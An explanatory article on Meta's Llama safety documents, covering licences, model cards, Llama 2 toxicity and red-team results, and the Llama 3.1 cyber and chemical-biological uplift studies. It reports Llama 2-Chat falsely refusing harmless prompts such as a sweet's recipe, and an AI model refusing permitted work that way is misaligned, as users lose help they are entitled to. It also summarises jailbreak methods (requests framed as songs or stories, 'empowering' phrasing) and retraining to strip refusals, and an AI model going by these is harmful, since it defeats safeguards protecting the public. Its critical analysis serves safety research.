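# Llama's safety documentation: papers, model cards, responsible use guides and acceptable use policy

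## The documents published with each Llama release

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta released in stages between February 2023 and April 2025. Meta published the models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them. This is called an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, run their best-known models on their own servers and sell access to them. Calling Llama open source would be inaccurate, because Meta attaches conditions. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes the terms as a "bespoke commercial license", and the European Open Source AI Index, an independent database that grades how open AI models are, notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise it as an open licence.

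Meta published papers, test results, advice and rules along with the weights. It loses control of a copy once somebody downloads it, so it has to rely on these documents for much of the protection that monitoring and updates provide for a model on a company's own servers.

### The releases

Meta announced the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access only to researchers, case by case, in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". LLaMA was a base model that continued a given text, and Meta had not trained it to act as an assistant or refuse harmful requests.

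With Llama 2, released on 18 July 2023, Meta opened the download to the general public, allowed commercial use, and added Llama 2-Chat, a version trained further for conversation and safety. Meta then had refusals to describe and test, so its safety documents grew.

Llama 3 followed on 18 April 2024, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Three updates came out that year. Llama 3.1, on 23 July, included a model with 405 billion weights. Llama 3.2, on 25 September, ranged from 1 billion to 90 billion and added models that accept images. Llama 3.3, on 6 December, was a single 70-billion model. The last release in the line, Llama 4, came on 5 April 2025 as two models, Scout and Maverick. They have 109 billion and 400 billion weights in total, but each uses only 17 billion at a time. These dates and sizes come from a list in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter post published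 two days after that release. The post describes the 405-billion model as the first open-weight model to compete with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which helps to explain why Meta documented Llama 3.1 more heavily than any other version. Meta's later models are named Muse.

### The kinds of document

The longest documents are the research papers, which Meta's scientists write for other scientists. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's training, safety training and test results in more than seventy pages. It includes methods as well as results because the researchers wanted other groups to be able to reproduce the safety work and improve on it.

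A model card is much shorter. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, and it is meant for people deciding whether to use a model. The card for Llama 2 is a single table at the back of the paper. It lists the training dates, the hardware, the sources of data, the intended uses and the uses that Meta considers out of scope, which then included every language except English. Later cards are separate documents. The Llama 3.1 card is on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, below the full text of the licence and the use policy.

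The licence is a contract, read by whoever is responsible for the user's conduct, often a company lawyer. Meta calls every version since Llama 2 a community licence. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), for example, a user may copy, distribute and modify the model free of charge, but must display the words "Built with Llama" on any product that contains it. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask Meta for separate permission. The acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, from terrorism to the unlicensed practice of medicine. It is a separate document, but the licence incorporates it by reference, so violating the policy breaches the contract.

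Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) is for developers who build products on Llama. It explains how to choose a use, fine-tune the model for it, filter inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. It refers developers to the paper and the model card for the model's capabilities and limits. By the time of Llama 4, Meta had renamed it the Developer Use Guide.

Meta published the last of these documents, its Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, two months before Llama 4. It sets out the levels of risk at which Meta would withhold a model or stop developing it. The framework covers Meta's own decisions, and its most likely readers are governments and outside critics.

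| Release | Date | Research paper | Model card | Licence | Use policy | Guide for developers | Risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 Feb 2023 | Yes | Yes | Research only | None announced | None announced | None |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Yes | Yes, inside the paper | Community | Yes | Yes | None |
| Llama 3 | 18 Apr 2024 | Followed in July 2024 | Yes | Community | Yes | Yes | None |
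| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Community | Yes | Yes | None |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 Sept 2024 | None of its own | Yes | Community | Yes | Yes | None |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 Dec 2024 | None of its own | Yes | Community | Yes | No known edition of its own | None |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | None | Yes | Community | Yes | Yes, under the new name | Yes |

After 2023, Meta routinely published legal terms and advice with Llama releases but published fewer papers. The last paper, from July 2024, covers both Llama 3 and 3.1. For Llama 4, the European Open Source AI Index found only a model card and a general web page.

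### Why documents matter more when the weights are public

If OpenAI learns of a trick that gets dangerous instructions out of a model on its servers, it can put a filter in front of the model, retrain it, or close the accounts of the people using the trick. Every customer gets the corrected version as soon as the company switches it on. OpenAI can also check its logs to see how often the trick worked. The safety document for such a model describes something the company still holds and can change.

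Meta has none of these means for a downloaded copy of Llama. It says it "cannot access, view, or use" what people type into a downloaded model, or what the model produces, unless a user sends that material to Meta or publishes it. Meta therefore learns about misuse of downloaded models only when someone reports it or the results appear in public.

Meta also cannot take a copy back. If a user breaks the licence terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing or verifying the deletion. It can stop handing out new copies. For instance, it has removed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from its own download process and directs people to Llama 3.3 as a better replacement, but existing copies of the older model still work. Many copies of Llama models exist. Hugging Face's counter for the smallest Llama 3.1 model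 shows more than 1.5 million downloads in a single month, many of them presumably by automated systems, and the licence allows each recipient to pass copies on.

Llama's licence lets developers modify the model, and Meta encourages them to train it further. Further training can also remove the refusals that Meta added through safety training.

Meta has to test a Llama model before release, because any flaw it finds afterward stays in every downloaded copy. It trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and published its scores, but held back the weights because, according to a footnote in the Llama 2 paper, the team had lacked the time to red-team it sufficiently (to have testers deliberately try to get harmful output from it). A company hosting its own model could have opened it to a few customers and kept testing, but for Meta a delay was the only cautious choice.

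Corrections after release can reach users only through a new version of the model or a new document, and both are slow. Meta acknowledges this in the model cards, where it describes each Llama as a "static model". In the cards for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta added that future versions "will be released as we improve model safety with community feedback". In the Llama 4 card, Meta (2025) wrote that future versions "may be released as we improve model behavior". A single sentence of boilerplate is weak evidence, but this is where Meta states how fixes will arrive, and in the later wording it no longer promises new versions or mentions safety.

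Each version of Llama has its own licence and use policy, so a new version's rules, like its improvements, reach only the people who switch to it. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbid using the model's output to train other AI models. From Llama 3.1 onward, Meta permits this if the new model's name begins with "Llama", but anyone still running Llama 3 is bound by the old rule. Likewise, a ban that Meta adds to a later model's policy does not by itself apply to people who stay with an earlier model.

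Many people use Llama through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft instead of downloading it. These hosts can filter, monitor and update their services much as OpenAI can, but they decide whether to do so, and Meta's documents are their main source of information. Open weights also make some outside checking easier. A researcher who doubts a figure in a Llama paper can test the same model Meta released, without asking permission or worrying that Meta has since changed it.

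On balance, the arrangement moves responsibility to the people who build with the model. Meta acknowledges this in the Llama 3.1 card, where it writes that developers are "in the driver seat" on safety for their own products. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a Washington think tank's commentary on the first edition of the guide, objected that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in those developers while giving them too little specific guidance. If the documents are vague or wrong, developers have no later update to rely on.

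### Four questions to put to each document

A long document can still give a developer or a critic little to use. Readers can find the useful parts by asking what Meta measured, what the result was, whether an outsider could check it, and whether the document binds anyone. The Llama 3.1 model card shows why each question matters.

For the most common uses, such as chatbots and coding assistants, Meta tested Llama 3.1 only together with Llama Guard 3, a separate program that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and can block the unsafe ones. This is sensible, since Meta tells developers to deploy the two together. But the Llama 3.1 download does not include the filter, and a developer could not learn from a good score for the pair how the model behaves alone.

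The card gives scores, mostly to one decimal place, on some two dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but no figures for any safety test. Meta reports that it ran tests "designed to assess whether" the model could meaningfully help an attacker with chemical or biological weapons, without giving the results. The card also omits results for child safety and cyberattacks, though it directs readers to a separate paper on cyberattacks.

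Checking a claim about a Llama model requires more than access to its weights. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a public mathematics test on Llama 3.1 and compare scores. But Meta built its own sets of hostile prompts for the safety tests, and an outsider without those prompts and the grading rules can run only a similar test. Experiments on people are even harder to repeat, because they require recruiting participants and, where the subject is weapons, handling material that nobody wants to publish.

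The use policy is the only safety document that the licence makes part of the contract, and it binds the user. The model card and the responsible use guide tell developers what they "should" do, but a developer who ignores that advice breaks the agreement only if the conduct also violates the use policy. Meta itself has almost no obligations. It supplies the model "as is", disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, and makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model is fit for a given purpose. The Frontier AI Framework covers Meta's own conduct, but it is a company policy that Meta can rewrite. The Llama 3.1 licence does not require Meta to run a safety test, publish the result, or tell existing users if the result later turns out to be wrong.

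## Safety evidence in the Llama 2 paper and model card

Nathan Lambert estimated in the newsletter Interconnects that almost half of the Llama 2 paper is about safety. Touvron and colleagues report tests at each stage of the model's development, from the raw training text to the finished chatbot. Every model they compare dates from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now of historical interest, but they still show what Meta checked before it released the weights.

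### Training data and toxicity

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 90% of them English. It excluded its own users' data and some sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals. It did not filter out hateful or abusive text. Touvron and colleagues explain that a model that has seen hate speech can be better at detecting it, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove material about some demographic groups. They observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples in later safety training.

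To estimate how much toxic text remained in the pretraining corpus, Meta ran a classifier, a smaller model that recognises hate speech, over a 10% sample of the documents. The classifier scored each line, and Meta averaged those scores for each document. About 0.2% of the documents scored as more likely toxic than not. That share is small, but the corpus is very large, and averaging can hide a few vile lines in a long document.

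The team then tested the models on two public benchmarks. ToxiGen consists of sentences about 13 minority groups, and the score is the share of a model's responses that a classifier labels toxic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

| Llama 2 size | Toxic, base model | Toxic, chat model | Truthful and informative, base model | Truthful and informative, chat model |
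|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% | 50.18% | 64.14% |

The 13B and 70B Llama 2 base models produced slightly more toxic output than the first LLaMA models of similar size. Safety training then reduced the share of toxic output to nearly zero, below ChatGPT's 0.20%, but ChatGPT scored higher on truthfulness, at 78.46%.

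A score of zero on a public benchmark is hard to interpret. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), an outside study of Llama 2-Chat, starts from the hypothesis that such scores reflect overfitting, meaning that a model has learned to do well on the familiar test while still behaving badly elsewhere. Touvron and colleagues had also cautioned in the Llama 2 paper that these benchmarks, mostly designed for base models, might miss attacks aimed at a chatbot.

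### Safety training

Meta began by having annotators write hostile prompts and the safe answers the model should give. The prompts covered illegal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Annotators also varied the style of attack, for example by using role-play, false premises or misspellings. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.

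It switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers and picks the safer one. Meta uses many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

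where the two $r$ terms are its scores for the chosen and rejected answers, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $m$ is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead.

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two goals conflict. For example, an answer explaining how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. During training, Meta used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the rule depended heavily on tagging the right prompts.

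The last technique was context distillation. The researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give it without the instruction. This made some good answers vaguer, so they kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

Safety training could make the model too cautious. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions on the same set of roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, with different amounts of safety data, from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples. As the amount of safety data increased, safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed flat. But Meta's own reward models produced these scores, so they are weak evidence of how users would find the model.

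Meta also measured false refusals, where the model refuses harmless prompts, and the results were less favorable. When trained on all the safety data, the model refused eight of the ordinary prompts in the helpfulness set, or about 0.05%. On 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, the rate rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data. For example, the model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it treated the name as a reference to a drug.

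*Llama We Doing This Again?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong soon after release, dismissed the 0.05% figure as absurd and collected refusals that users had already run into. A commenter replied that the figure applied only to Meta's helpfulness prompts. The commenter was right, but the complaint is still partly valid because neither of Meta's figures estimates how often real users would encounter a refusal. Touvron and colleagues concede that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far".

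### Human ratings of hostile prompts

For the main safety test, Meta collected 1,351 single hostile prompts and 623 longer conversations. Three people rated each answer from 5 (safe and very helpful) to 1 (a severe violation). An answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2.

Meta published the resulting violation rates for the 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B chat models only as bars in a chart. *Llama We Doing This Again?* estimates from the chart that the rates were about 4% for Llama 2 and 7% for ChatGPT. For a set this size, 4% is roughly 80 prompts. Lambert noticed that the 34B model looked less safe than the other sizes, particularly in longer conversations.

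Touvron and colleagues write that the open model Falcon had a much lower average rating than the 34B Llama 2-Chat model, although their violation percentages looked similar, and add "(3.88 vs 4.45)". These numbers are more likely average ratings out of five than violation percentages. If they were percentages, Falcon would be the safer of the two, but the text ranks it behind Llama 2-Chat. Falcon tended to give one- or two-sentence answers, which seldom broke a rule but often failed to help.

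Most of the models produced more violations in longer conversations than in response to single prompts. Llama 2-Chat did worst on unqualified advice, partly because its responses sometimes lacked a disclaimer that it was not a professional.

The Llama 2 paper acknowledges limits to these results: the prompts cover only part of what people might ask, the guidelines and the raters are subjective, and the content standards are "likely to be biased towards" Llama 2-Chat. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat to follow those standards and then used them to grade competing models.

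According to an appendix to the Llama 2 paper, Meta's human evaluations gave Llama 2-Chat, ChatGPT, Falcon and Google's PaLM a system prompt telling them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Two other open models, MPT and Vicuna, got their usual system prompts, which do not mention harm. If the safety test used the same set-up, which seems likely, MPT and Vicuna were at a disadvantage, and a developer who dropped Meta's prompt could not rely on the published violation rate.

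Meta's public claims went further than this evidence. The day after release, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said Llama 2 was safer than any other large language model available on the internet, according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*. Meta's raters had not compared it with GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude.

### The red team and the delayed 34B model

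Clegg also cited the 350 people who had spent months stress-testing the models. Touvron and colleagues put the number at "over 350" and described the group as employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Some were specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law and civil rights. The testers tried to get the models to help with criminal plans, human trafficking and controlled drugs, and to produce sexual content, privacy violations and bad health or financial advice. They wrote some prompts in other languages, but looked for harmful output only in English.

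Testers found that early versions of the model would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway. They could often get past a refusal by asking for a song or a story, or by phrasing the request in positive, "empowering" language. Meta used the testers' conversations as training data and then had them test the next version.

The researchers tracked progress by counting the prompts per hour with which each tester drew a violating answer. For the 7B model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time a tester needed to find a working attack rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours. This is a real improvement, but it would hardly stop someone willing to keep trying. Meta did not report these figures for the larger models, or how many people or hours went into each round.

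The Llama 2 paper also reported that each new version resisted, on average, 90% of the attacks that had worked on the previous version. This is weaker evidence, because Meta had trained on data from the red-teaming exercises that found those attacks.

Meta held back both the base and chat versions of the 34B model because it lacked time for red-teaming. This is a rare recorded case of safety testing delaying a Llama release. Training the two versions had taken just over a million hours of processor time, almost a third of the total for Llama 2. Lambert suspected that the real cause was the chat model's worse safety results. The charts make that plausible, but Meta did not give it as a reason. Meta described the decision as a delay, but the standalone model card it later distributed lists only the 7B, 13B and 70B models.

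### The warnings in the model card

Meta's warnings in the model card are broader than its test results. Meta says that it tested the model in English, that this testing "has not covered, nor could it cover all scenarios", and that nobody can predict the model's outputs in advance. It therefore says developers should run safety tests suited to their own product before deploying it, and refers them to the Responsible Use Guide for advice.

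The model card printed in the paper contains no safety scores and refers readers to the paper's safety section. Meta's standalone card includes the ToxiGen and TruthfulQA results but omits violation rates, false refusals and red-teaming results. Someone who read only the standalone card would see toxicity of 0.00% or 0.01% for the chat models and would not learn that testers could still get the 7B model to produce unsafe responses every few hours.

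In the standalone card, Meta also loosened the language rule, keeping the English-only scope but allowing developers to fine-tune Llama 2 for other languages if they comply with the licence and use policy. Meta had no safety results for such versions, so the developers would have to produce them.

### What Meta told governments

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas, including model evaluations and red-teaming. Meta was one of six companies that published a response, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request did not require test results for a particular model such as Llama 2.

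A week before the summit, scientists at an event at the Royal Society in London got Llama 2 to produce misinformation within a day. TIME reported that its output included a claim that garlic could help prevent COVID-19 and libellous statements about a climate scientist. This fits the red team's finding that patient testers could still get harmful output from the model.

In a March submission to the US government, Meta (2024) wrote that it had examined risk areas for Llama 2 "relevant to our use cases" and applied suitable mitigations. That is a narrow test for a model that people outside the company can download and use for other purposes. Meta also urged the government to help standardise threat models and evaluations so that companies could measure risk consistently. Without such standards, Meta had itself chosen the risks, prompts and grading rules for Llama 2.

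### What Meta left out

Touvron and colleagues describe the training data as "publicly available online sources" but do not name those sources or the sites they excluded. Lambert found this vagueness striking in such a detailed paper. Meta later defended withholding datasets, telling the US government that sharing them could carry risks and that developers do not need them to fine-tune a model. But without the data, outsiders cannot repeat the toxicity measurement or look for dangerous technical material in the corpus.

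The paper reports the results of its weapons testing in one sentence. Red-teamers tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Touvron and colleagues do not explain what the testers asked or what "marginal" meant. They list cybersecurity among the red team's specialisms, but not biology, chemistry or nuclear science. They also did not run a controlled study comparing people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without. Meta published its first such studies for Llama a year later, with Llama 3.1.

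The rest of the red team's work appears only as selected examples and overall figures. Meta collected ratings of how risky each conversation was and analysed them by topic, but did not publish the breakdown, so a developer building a medical chatbot, for instance, could not look up how often testers obtained dangerous health advice.

The most serious omission in the Llama 2 paper is that it reports no test of how well the model's refusals would survive if users retrained the weights. *Llama We Doing This Again?* pointed out that the red team had apparently attacked the model only through prompts, although users could also retrain it. *BadLlama* (2023) likewise objected that Meta's safety training had failed to address this threat.

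Some users would not need to remove the chat models' refusals, because Meta also released the base models, which had no safety training. It advised developers to deploy these "only after significant safety tuning". Meta used the roughly 2,000 hostile prompts to test only the chat versions.

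## The weapons and cyberattack uplift studies in the Llama 3.1 paper

The Llama 3.1 paper, published in July 2024, reports two controlled uplift studies, a kind of study missing from the Llama 2 paper. In one, Meta employees tried to break into practice computers. In the other, teams of two planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks. Meta found no significant uplift in either study and concluded that there was a low risk that the release would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

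An uplift study tests whether people with the model get further than people without it. Red-teaming can show that a model will supply dangerous information, but it cannot settle this question because the same information may be available through a web search.

### The cyberattack study

Meta gives the cyberattack study one paragraph in the Llama 3.1 paper. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper that Meta released the same day, describes it in much more detail. Of 141 employees who volunteered, 62 finished the study. Half were experts who had attacked computer systems at work or in competitions, and half were technical staff without that background.

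Each person spent an hour trying to take full control of a practice machine with a search engine but no language model. They then spent an hour attacking a different machine with a search engine and the 405-billion-parameter Llama in a chat window, most of them after a break of five to ten minutes. The researchers divided the attack into four phases, from scanning the network to gaining full control, and counted how many phases people completed. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using a record of what they had typed.

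The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with the model than without it. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. The p-values were 0.34 for the novices and 0.75 for the experts, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

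The study's main weakness is that everyone used the model second, so its effect can't be separated from anything else that changed between the first hour and the second. People may have done better in the second hour just because they had practiced on another machine, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Tiredness, or a meeting due to start before the session ended, would make it look less useful. Wan and colleagues list practice and time pressure among their caveats, but nobody can tell from the data which had the stronger effect.

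The researchers had half of each group attack one machine first and half attack the other, so any difference in difficulty should roughly cancel out. Meta left this out of the Llama 3.1 paper and wrote only that the two challenges were of similar difficulty. The researchers could have controlled for the effect of practice in much the same way, by giving half the participants the model in the first hour.

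The study also had smaller problems. Both machines were easy by the standards of the hacking site that supplied them, so the study has little bearing on harder targets. The sample was "smaller than preferred" because the researchers ran short of volunteers, supervisors and accounts. One participant lost time by letting the model finish its long answers so that the observers would have the full text.

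Participants in the uplift study used what Wan and colleagues call an "unmoderated" version of the 405-billion-parameter model. They do not define the word, which presumably means that no filter stood between the user and the model. For a separate phishing test they used a "helpful-only" version, meaning one without the usual safety tuning. It is unclear whether the uplift participants also had the helpful-only version or one that could still refuse requests, and Meta does not address this in the Llama 3.1 paper.

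Meta writes there that both groups "demonstrated insignificant uplift" over the open internet. That could mean the uplift was tiny or that it was not statistically significant, and the data support only the second reading. Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in their main text, but in the appendix they correctly write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or some unmeasured bias produced the differences.

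### The chemical and biological weapons study

Meta designed the weapons study with specialists in chemical, biological and related weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering the main stages from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Because the exercise ended with a written plan, it didn't measure whether the teams could carry one out.

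All the teams had internet access, and all but the control teams also had Llama 3, in either the 70-billion-parameter or the 405-billion-parameter version. Meta equipped the model to search the web, run code and retrieve passages from a preloaded library of hundreds of scientific papers.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored four stages of each attack plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. Meta then used a Delphi process to reduce bias and variability in the scores. In this process, experts typically see one another's judgments and revise their own over several rounds. Meta combined the stage scores into a single total for each plan.

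Meta found no significant uplift when it compared all the Llama teams with all the control teams, or when it looked separately at each model or at chemical and biological scenarios. It reviewed the results with the specialists before concluding that the risk was low.

Meta disclosed little else about the outcome. It did not report the number of teams, average scores, effect size, p-value or confidence interval, so readers cannot tell whether the Llama teams scored slightly lower than the control teams or much higher with widely varying scores. It also did not explain how it assigned teams to the two conditions or whether the scorers knew which teams had used the model.

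Meta mentions a preliminary study with "a robust power analysis ensuring that our sample size was sufficient". Researchers use a power analysis to calculate how many participants a study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size. A sample sufficient to detect a very large effect may be far too small to detect a moderate one, and Meta does not say which effect size it chose.

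Meta also does not state whether it tested a version without safeguards. This is a serious omission, since users can retrain Llama to remove its refusals. If the tested model refused some requests, the Llama teams had a less useful assistant than a determined attacker could have. Meta evidently had a suitable version, since Wan and colleagues used one for phishing. Other companies were already testing such versions. A table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions of Claude 3.

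### Why "not significant" differs from "no effect"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model made no difference. Data that are unsurprising under that assumption also fit many others. Results from a small study with scattered scores can be compatible with both no uplift and quite a lot of it.

How much uplift a study could miss depends mainly on its size. Meta gave no team numbers, so the figures below are an illustration with invented ones. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest detectable difference is about

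$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

$n$ is the number of teams in each group, and $d$ is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much scores vary between teams. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square root is the uncertainty in the difference between the two group averages. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

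| Teams in each group (illustration) | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations | Control teams that an average Llama team would then outscore |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 89% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 65% |

Even a study with twenty teams in each group, which would require 80 people working for six hours each, could reliably detect only an uplift large enough to raise the average team above about four-fifths of the control teams. If the true uplift were half a standard deviation, the study would miss it about two-thirds of the time. If the two groups had identical average scores, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would still run from −0.62 to +0.62 standard deviations.

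Splitting the results into subgroups makes differences even harder to detect. If half of those 20 teams worked on chemical scenarios and half on biological ones, each comparison would have 10 teams a side, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to 1.25. Meta presents its subgroup results as a sign that the finding holds up, but smaller groups are less likely to produce a significant result whether or not the model helps.

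In the cyberattack study each person was compared with themselves, so the formula becomes $2.8/\sqrt{n}$. For 31 people that gives about 0.50 standard deviations of the paired differences, meaning the changes from each person's first hour to their second. This is a best case, because Wan and colleagues compared how quickly people got through the phases using a log-rank test, which in its ordinary form doesn't account for the same people appearing in both conditions. They acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects. A larger sample would not have fixed the order problem, because practice would still have affected people's second hour.

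Averages can also hide the few high scorers, who matter most. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam model and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so both medians were zero and the comparison depended on the three people who scored above zero. Meta's weapons study could have had a similar pattern, with most teams failing and one or two doing well, but readers can't tell without the distribution of scores.

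To support its claim of low risk statistically, Meta needed to decide in advance how much uplift it would consider dangerous, then show that the upper bound of its confidence interval was below that level. Meta may have done this internally, but others cannot do it from the published result.

### The case for Meta's studies

A strength of the weapons study is that specialists helped design it and reviewed the results. Their judgment is evidence that does not depend on a significance test. If they had read every plan and found that none could work, that would be reassuring even with few teams, but Meta does not report whether any were workable.

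The web-only baseline was a good choice too, because it shows what the model adds to information that anyone can already find. It is more demanding than the baseline in Reflection's trial, where Beam could have matched Kimi K3 even if both helped people a great deal. Meta also gave the Llama teams search, code execution and a library of papers that the control teams did not get, so the study had a fair chance of detecting uplift.

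Meta's findings also fit the other evidence from that time. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, an OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. Anthropic's trial with Claude 3 also had a null result. The agreement makes a dramatic effect from Llama 3.1 less likely, but several of these studies were small. RAND's exercise had 15 teams, and Anthropic's trial had 30 experts.

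Good uplift studies are also hard to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that such studies can take months to plan and carry out. The pilot had five people in each group. The group with AI tended to do better, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

Meta deserves credit for publishing the weapons study at all, and it had good reason to keep the attack plans secret. But it could have published the missing statistics, such as the number of teams, without making anyone more dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A company would publish ordinary details of method and give the sensitive ones to an independent body, whose statement would appear in the company's report. The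 standard appeared a year after the Llama 3.1 paper, and its first version covers automated tests, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. But its criteria include measures of uncertainty, the safeguards active during testing and the level of agreement between human graders. Meta reported none of these for the weapons study, although the ideas were not new in 2025.

### Later uplift studies by other groups

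The clearest example of better reporting is a laboratory trial from the research group Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the main outcome beforehand and tested the models with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

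This was a null result as well. Of the people with access to models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely. A government could use that range to judge how serious the risk is.

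The trial also shows that a power analysis is little guarantee of an adequate sample. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks were much harder than expected, and they calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They published these figures as a limitation. Meta's planning may have gone better, but readers need its figures, not just its assurance, to judge whether the sample was sufficient.

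Even a well-reported null result can quickly become outdated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and lab notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use the right pieces and the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Bad advice from the models caused some of the failures, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Meta's result for Llama 3.1 is likewise a poor guide to any later open-weight model.

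Results have been quite different on computer-based tasks, which are closer to Meta's planning exercise. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, which avoids the fixed order of Meta's cyberattack study. Participants knew which condition they were in. Nearly 90% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

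The results may differ from those of Meta's weapons study because this study used models about a year newer, or because questions with a correct answer suit a model better than an open-ended plan. This study may also have been better at detecting an effect. Readers could weigh these explanations if Meta had published its effect size and interval.

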